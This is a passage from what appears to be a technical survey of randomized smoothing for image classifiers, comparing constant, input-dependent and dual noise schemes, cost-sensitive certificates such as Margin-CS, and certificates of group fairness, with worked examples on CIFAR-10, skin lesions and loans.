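No independent group appears to have replicated PER, and the most closely related work comes from overlapping teams. Most other work on weak classes still concerns adversarial training. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* argues that earlier methods set their class weights by rules of thumb, and instead searches for the weights and the network jointly. *GF-Score* argues that all these methods work during training, so they don't help an operator who has to use a model as it is.

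One other method trains smoothed classifiers with particular classes in mind, and lets the developer choose them. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* addresses cases where some mistakes are worse than others, such as labelling a malignant tumour benign. Its training methods range from giving more weight to examples where a mistake would be serious to optimising the certified radius separately for different subgroups of the data. The latter targets the radius directly, which PER does only indirectly. But preventing mistakes that the developer has judged serious is a different goal from making sure no class is left far behind, and the weakest class may not be one the developer marked as important.

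## Changing the noise or the certificate for different inputs and classes

Besides retraining a network for its worst class, a developer can change the noise level for all inputs or only some. A developer can also keep the noise level the same and certify each input only against harmful mistakes.

### One smaller noise level

Less noise narrows the accuracy gap between classes. Mohapatra and colleagues measured a gap of 39.5 points between the best and worst CIFAR-10 classes at σ = 0.50 and 25.6 points at σ = 0.12. Súkeník and colleagues found the same trend over eight training runs at each noise level, with the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies falling from 12.2 points at σ = 0.50 to 9.7 at σ = 0.25 and 7.6 at σ = 0.12.

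The drawback is that the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.46 at σ = 0.12. This cap reduces the radii of the strongest classes most. A ship image with a radius of 0.9 at σ = 0.50 loses about half of it, while a cat image with a radius of 0.1 need not lose any. The gap between the two classes' average radii narrows partly because ships lose protection, which does not make cats more robust.

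Less noise may not help the worst class at a fixed positive radius. For the noise-trained networks that Jin and colleagues started from, the worst class had the same certified accuracy at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.12 as with σ = 0.50, although 50 images per class are too few to rank the noise levels.

### Noise that varies with the input

No single σ suits every image. Near a decision boundary, wide noise reaches into other classes, so an image there needs a smaller σ to keep its label. An image far from any boundary can take more noise and get a larger radius. Súkeník and colleagues tested a varying σ on their two-class data in the plane, where smoothing shrinks a narrow wedge. Compared with a constant σ of 0.6, a varying σ with the same average restored the correct label to some of the wedge's points, and certified accuracy no longer dropped abruptly at the cap.

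The radius formula of Cohen and colleagues assumes that the smoothed classifier uses the same σ at x and at every perturbed version of x. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who moves the input may also change σ.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in the plane. The base classifier returns label 1 within distance 1 of the origin and label 0 everywhere else, and for each input the developer searches for the σ that gives the largest certified radius. At the point (50, 0), σ = 20 gives a radius of about 77 for label 0, and a larger σ gives more. The origin is well within that radius. But at the origin, a search that starts from σ = 0.25 moves to an even smaller σ, almost every noisy copy stays in the disc, and the label is 1, so the certificate at (50, 0) is false. If every input used σ = 20, the certificate would be true, because the smoothed classifier would return label 0 everywhere,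 including at the origin.

Several earlier papers certified images in this way, and Súkeník and colleagues consider their results invalid. One team later gave its classifier a memory that stores the certified ball around each past input, and the classifier gives every later input inside that ball the same label. The guarantee then depends on the order in which inputs arrive, so two phones running the same model could label the same image differently. Súkeník and colleagues add that such a memory makes the radius formula meaningless. A developer could give every CIFAR-10 test image a radius of 4 or 5, regardless of the network, because the images are too far apart for their balls to overlap.

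### Limiting how fast the noise changes

Súkeník and colleagues restore the guarantee by making σ change slowly. They fix a rate r and require, for every pair of inputs,

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r‖x₀ − x₁‖

If the noise level at x₀ is σ₀, then the noise level at any point a distance R from x₀ must lie between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR).

1. Pick a distance R and take the two extreme noise levels possible there.
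2. For each extreme, find the worst-case base classifier, which gives label A to a share p_A of the noisy copies of x₀ but as few copies as possible of an input at distance R. When the two noise levels differ, its boundary is a sphere instead of a flat surface.
3. Compute how many copies of the perturbed input get another label. This requires the noncentral chi-squared distribution, which gives the share of a Gaussian cloud that falls inside an off-centre ball.
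4. Repeat for larger R until that share reaches one half at either extreme. The last safe distance is the certified radius.

Two checks per distance are enough because every noise level between two safe extremes is provably safe too. The radius also provably never exceeds the one that a constant σ₀ would give for the same p_A, so varying the noise can help an image only by giving it a better σ₀.

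### Why high dimensions leave little room

In high dimensions, the length of the noise is almost always close to σ√d, so its length in a single noisy copy is enough to distinguish two similar values of σ. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, the length is about 27.7 with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Suppose a base classifier returns B for every copy within 26.6 of the input x and A for all others. At σ = 0.50, about 99.9% of copies get label A. At σ = 0.47, a typical copy is only 26.0 from x, and about 95% get label B. Lowering σ by 6% therefore changes the smoothed label from A to B for the same input.

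In two dimensions, a similar classifier would give label B to 0.10% of copies at σ = 0.50 and 0.11% at σ = 0.47. No real image classifier works like this, but the certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same p_A.

Súkeník and colleagues calculate how much σ can decrease between an input and a neighbouring point before certification becomes impossible. The table gives this limit as a percentage decrease.

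| Data | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.4 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 and σ = 0.50, constant noise gives a radius of more than 1. Certifying a radius of 1 with varying noise requires σ to be at least about 0.477 at every point within that distance. In practice the minimum is higher, because the 0.477 figure leaves out the effect of moving the input.

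Larger images also lie farther apart, which gives σ more distance over which to change. But they lie farther from the decision boundary too, so they need more noise to get proportionally larger radii. Súkeník and colleagues estimate that the permitted rate r falls as 1/d and that the permitted relative difference in σ between two typical test images falls as 1/√d.

### Effect on class accuracies

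For their experiments, Súkeník and colleagues based σ on how isolated an image is:

σ(x) = σ_b·exp(r(D(x) − m))

D(x) is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, σ_b is the base noise level, and m is 5 on CIFAR-10. Isolated images were expected to lie far from the decision boundary. With r = 0.01, the average σ was only about 5% above σ_b. Even between opposite corners of the cube of valid pixel values, a distance of 55, σ could differ by a factor of at most 1.74.

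The table gives the standard deviation of the ten CIFAR-10 class accuracies, in percentage points, averaged over eight runs.

| σ_b | Constant noise at σ_b | Constant noise, same average as varying | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.50 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 12.0 |

Varying the noise left the gaps between classes essentially unchanged and gave no higher certified accuracy than constant noise with the same average. On the networks of Cohen and colleagues, which were trained at σ_b, varying the noise at prediction slightly widened the spread across classes, from 13.1 to 14.2 points at σ_b = 0.50. Súkeník and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between training and prediction noise.

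Varying the noise during training had a larger effect. With a training rate of 0.04, the spread fell from 10.7 to 8.1 points at σ_b = 0.25 and from 15.3 to 11.7 at σ_b = 0.50. A rate of 0.1 increased the spread to 23.0 at σ_b = 0.50. The improvement at 0.04 may come mostly from the higher amount of training noise, not its variation, since that rate raises the average noise by roughly 22%. At a rate of 0.01, constant training noise with the same average did slightly better than varying noise at all three levels.

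Súkeník and colleagues suspect that their formula suits the wedge better than images, because the pixel distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar their content is.

### Noise that stays constant around each input

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025, *Dual Randomized Smoothing*) avoid the dimension limit by keeping σ exactly constant near each input and letting it change freely farther away. They prove that if σ is constant within distance R_σ of x, and the standard certified radius at that σ is R_c, the label is guaranteed not to change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c. The dimension limit applies only to pairs of points with different σ, and σ is the same everywhere within that distance of x.

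One method chooses σ with a second smoothed classifier, which predicts a noise level from a short list. The standard procedure certifies that choice within a radius R_σ. The method then smooths the image classifier with the chosen σ and certifies its label within a radius R_c. Each certificate fails with probability at most α/2, so the probability that either fails is at most α. To train the second classifier, the method labels each training image with the σ that gave it the largest certified radius.

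Prediction takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier methods that vary the noise were 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at radius 0.75 and 15.7% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, they were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at radius 1.0 and 9.1% at radius 1.5.

These are overall figures, and the gaps between classes could narrow or widen. Cats could get small σ and ships large σ, which would narrow the accuracy gap while widening the gap in radii. The classifier that picks σ could also be less stable on some classes than on others. If its choice for an image is split between two noise levels, the image gets a small R_σ, even if the image classifier is confident at both.

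### Certificates that count only harmful mistakes

A standard certificate treats every change of label as equally bad. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin et al.) lets the operator specify which changes matter with a cost matrix C, where C_yk is the cost of labelling an input of class y as class k. A zero means that the mistake isn't harmful enough to guard against. The set Ω_y of harmful labels for class y contains every k with C_yk above zero.

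Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the top label, and p_k the share that get label k. If the smoothed classifier labels the input correctly, the groupwise radius is

R_group = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(largest p_k among the labels k in Ω_y))

Perturbations within this distance cannot change the label to a harmful one, but they may change it to a harmless one. A pairwise radius uses the same formula for a single harmful label.

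In a hypothetical example, a photograph of a melanoma is smoothed at σ = 0.50. The operator worries only about benign labels, because either malignant label would lead to a biopsy.

| Label | Share of noisy copies | Harmful mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (correct) | 60% | |
| Basal cell carcinoma (malignant) | 30% | No |
| Benign mole | 7% | Yes |
| Benign keratosis | 3% | Yes |

The standard radius depends on the runner-up, basal cell carcinoma, and is 0.25 × (0.253 + 0.524) = 0.19. The groupwise radius depends instead on the benign mole label and is 0.25 × (0.253 + 1.476) = 0.43. An attacker with a perturbation of length 0.3 might change the prediction from "melanoma" to "basal cell carcinoma" but cannot change it to a benign label.

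The groupwise radius is never smaller than the standard one. The standard formula subtracts a term for the most frequent wrong label, and the groupwise formula subtracts one for the most frequent harmful label. The harmful labels are a subset of the wrong ones, so the groupwise term cannot be larger. The radii are equal when the most frequent wrong label is harmful.

The difference matters most for images on which the standard procedure abstains. If the shares were 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, no label would have a majority, so the short formula would certify nothing, but the groupwise radius would be 0.29.

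### The certification algorithm

Xin and colleagues draw noisy copies as in the standard procedure, but they count every label in the large set instead of only the guessed one. They then compute two radii.

1. Compute the standard radius in the usual way, with failure rate α.
2. Compute a second lower bound on p_A with failure rate α/2, and an upper bound on the share of each harmful label with failure rate α/(2|Ω_y|), where |Ω_y| is the number of harmful labels. Put the lower bound and the largest upper bound into the groupwise formula.
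3. Return the larger of the two radii, or abstain if neither is positive.

In the melanoma example, 100,000 copies and α = 0.001 would give a groupwise radius of about 0.42 instead of 0.43. Step 1 is still useful because splitting the failure rate loosens the bounds in step 2. With a noise-trained network, the standard estimate was larger for 0.9% of "cat" images when one label was harmful and for 22.1% when all nine were.

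Xin and colleagues prove that each radius is wrong with probability at most α. Returning the larger of the two raises the possible failure rate to 1.5α, or 0.15% at α = 0.001, because either could be wrong.

The algorithm also needs Ω_y, which depends on the true class. In a clinic that class is not yet known, so an operator would have to use the predicted label instead. The certificate would then guarantee that a small perturbation cannot change a "melanoma" prediction to benign, but it would not help a patient whose melanoma the classifier already labels benign.

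### Training against harmful mistakes

The certificate works with any network, but Xin and colleagues also propose a training method, Margin-CS, which adds two terms to the usual loss on noisy images. One enlarges the groupwise radius for ordinary classes, and the other enlarges the pairwise radii for sensitive classes, weighted by the costs in C. Both terms use the network's average confidence over the noise in place of vote counts. Each term acts only on images whose radius lies between zero and a threshold, which is higher for sensitive classes.

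They compared Margin-CS with plain noise training and with a version that puts more weight on the loss on sensitive classes. The table gives the percentage of sensitive CIFAR-10 test images with a groupwise radius above 0.5 at σ = 0.50.

| Harmful mistakes | Noise training | Reweighted | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as anything else | 22.3 | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| Cat labelled bird, deer or dog | 33.6 | 64.3 | 80.4 |
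| Cat labelled dog | 50.4 | 72.3 | 92.4 |
| Bird or deer labelled as anything else | 29.3 | 34.8 | 46.8 |

Overall accuracy was about 65% with noise training, 64% to 66% with reweighting and about 67% with Margin-CS.

In the noise-training column, counting only "dog" as harmful raises the share of certified cats from 22.3% to 50.4%. The smoothed classifier is unchanged, so the increase comes from the certificate alone.

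Reweighting raised "cat" by 28 points when every mistake counts, while principal eigenvalue regularization raised the worst class by 6 points at the same noise level and radius. Although the weight on sensitive images is only 1.1, each cat counts about ten times as much as any other image, because the loss, as Xin and colleagues write it, averages sensitive and ordinary images separately before adding them. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but that figure doesn't show how much any one class, such as "dog", lost.

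The definition sets the radius of a wrongly labelled image to zero, so the 92.4% implies that at least 92.4% of cats are labelled correctly. The best class in Mohapatra and colleagues' measurements at σ = 0.50 reached 81.9%. The network may do better on cats because it now labels many dogs as cats, which this cost matrix does not penalize.

Improving results for "cat" eventually lowers accuracy considerably on other classes. When Xin and colleagues raised the weights on both extra terms from 1 to 6, the share of cats certified rose from 22% to 81%, but overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3, which certified 51% of cats and gave 67% overall accuracy.

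The main earlier method for certifying robustness against especially harmful mistakes, by Zhang and Evans, doesn't use smoothing and cannot handle large networks. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, it certified 92.4% of cats against the label "dog", with an overall accuracy of 61.2%. Margin-CS certified 93.5%, with an overall accuracy of 80.9%.

### Skin lesions

Xin and colleagues also tested their method on HAM10k, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which they divided into benign and malignant. They weighted the error of labelling a malignant lesion as benign ten times as heavily as the reverse.

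| Method | Accuracy | Malignant lesions found | Certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 82.9 | 15.0 | 11.8 |
| MACER | 82.7 | 25.0 | 21.1 |
| Reweighted noise training | 80.5 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Margin-CS | 83.2 | 41.3 | 34.4 |

All figures are in per cent, and the last column covers only the sensitive images. Accuracy is almost useless here because a classifier that called every lesion benign would score about 83%, given that the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 17% of the test lesions were malignant. Margin-CS finds nearly three times as many malignant lesions as noise training but still misses 59% of the malignant lesions in the test set.

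With only two classes, the wrong label is always the runner-up, so the groupwise and standard radii are equal. The gains on HAM10k therefore come entirely from training.

### Equal protection or protection by harm

A cost matrix can narrow or widen the gaps between classes. If the operator marks "cat" as sensitive, the method helps the class that does worst under smoothing. But the most dangerous mistakes may involve a class that is already easy to recognise, such as stop signs, which have a distinctive shape. Marking that class as sensitive would increase its advantage and could reduce accuracy on weaker classes.

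Groupwise radii are also a poor way to compare classes. Two images with identical vote shares can have groupwise radii of 0.43 and 0.19 because the operator marked two labels as harmful for one image and every wrong label as harmful for the other. To check whether classes are equally protected, an evaluator has to compare standard radii.

A developer can reach equal protection by taking certificates away from strong classes, as a low noise level partly does. Equal protection also treats a cat mistaken for a dog as seriously as a missed melanoma. Protection by harm avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide how much each mistake matters, and the people harmed may not be the ones who decide. The operator of a medical classifier has good reason to weight mistakes by harm, since the two kinds of mistake are so unequal. Publishing each class's standard certified accuracy beside the groupwise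 figure would show which classes lost certified accuracy to achieve the improvement.

A cost matrix cannot protect particular groups of people within a class, because it has only one row per true class. A melanoma on dark skin gets the same costs as one on light skin. If melanomas on dark skin are harder for the network to classify, the certified radii will still differ between the two groups.

### Certificates of group fairness

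Researchers have also certified fairness between groups of people, but these certificates do not guarantee equal radii. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on a model's average loss on any fair population within a set Hellinger distance ρ of the training data. A population counts as fair here if each label is equally common in every group. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

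Suppose a bank has equally many male and female applicants, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women repay their loans. Its model misjudges 10% of men who repay, 20% of men who default, 30% of women who repay and 10% of women who default, for an overall error of 16%. In the nearest fair population, half of each group repays, and the error is 17.5%. The Hellinger distance between that population and the training data is about 0.07. If ρ is smaller than this distance, no fair population lies within ρ of the training data, and the method cannot give a certificate. If ρ is larger, the bound rises because the worst case can include more women who repay.

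This example assumes that only the sizes of the four subgroups change, which Kang, Li and colleagues call sensitive shifting. They also cover general shifting, in which people within each subgroup may differ from those in the training data. They prove that if the error in every subgroup of the fair population is at most ε, the rates of positive predictions differ between groups by at most ε, both overall and among people with the same true label.

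The certificate does not limit what an attacker can do to one person's data. A model could satisfy it even if a tiny perturbation would change the decision for every woman but no man.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, do use Gaussian noise, but they add it to the model's parameters and leave the input alone. Their method, FairSmooth, trains one model per group, with a penalty that keeps the models' parameters close together, and averages the parameters into one overall model. With K groups and a largest distance d between the parameters of any two group models, the smoothed overall model's output differs from that of each group's own smoothed model by at most

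(K − 1)d / (√(2π)·K·σ)

This holds for any input. Like a standard smoothing certificate, it relies on Gaussian averaging to keep the output from changing quickly, but here the output changes smoothly with the parameters.

The bound was 0.0147 on Adult, a data set for predicting income, and 0.0114 on COMPAS. With sex as the protected attribute, FairSmooth was 84% accurate on Adult, and its rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 5 points. The most accurate competing methods matched its accuracy, but their rates differed by 13 and 19 points.

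A small bound means that the shared model treats each group almost as well as that group's own model would. If a group's own model is poor, the shared model can be equally poor for that group. The bound falls to zero when the penalty makes all the group models identical, no matter how much accuracy differs between groups. It also compares two models on the same input, so it doesn't measure how far an attacker would have to move that input.

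A joint guarantee of robustness and fairness would have to set a minimum on the share of certified images in every class or group. The worst-class error bound of Jin and colleagues, which they describe as the first for smoothed classifiers, covers only unperturbed images. An evaluator can get a guarantee at a positive radius from test results. Suppose the standard procedure certifies 200 of 1,000 cat images with the correct label at radius 0.5. The lower confidence bound on the true certified accuracy for cats, with a failure rate of 0.5%, is then about 17%. If the evaluator does the same for all ten classes, all ten bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. With 10 certified images out of 50, the measured share is also 20%, but the bound is only about 8%. These bounds apply to new images from the same source and would not hold under the changes in population that Kang, Li and colleagues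 study.
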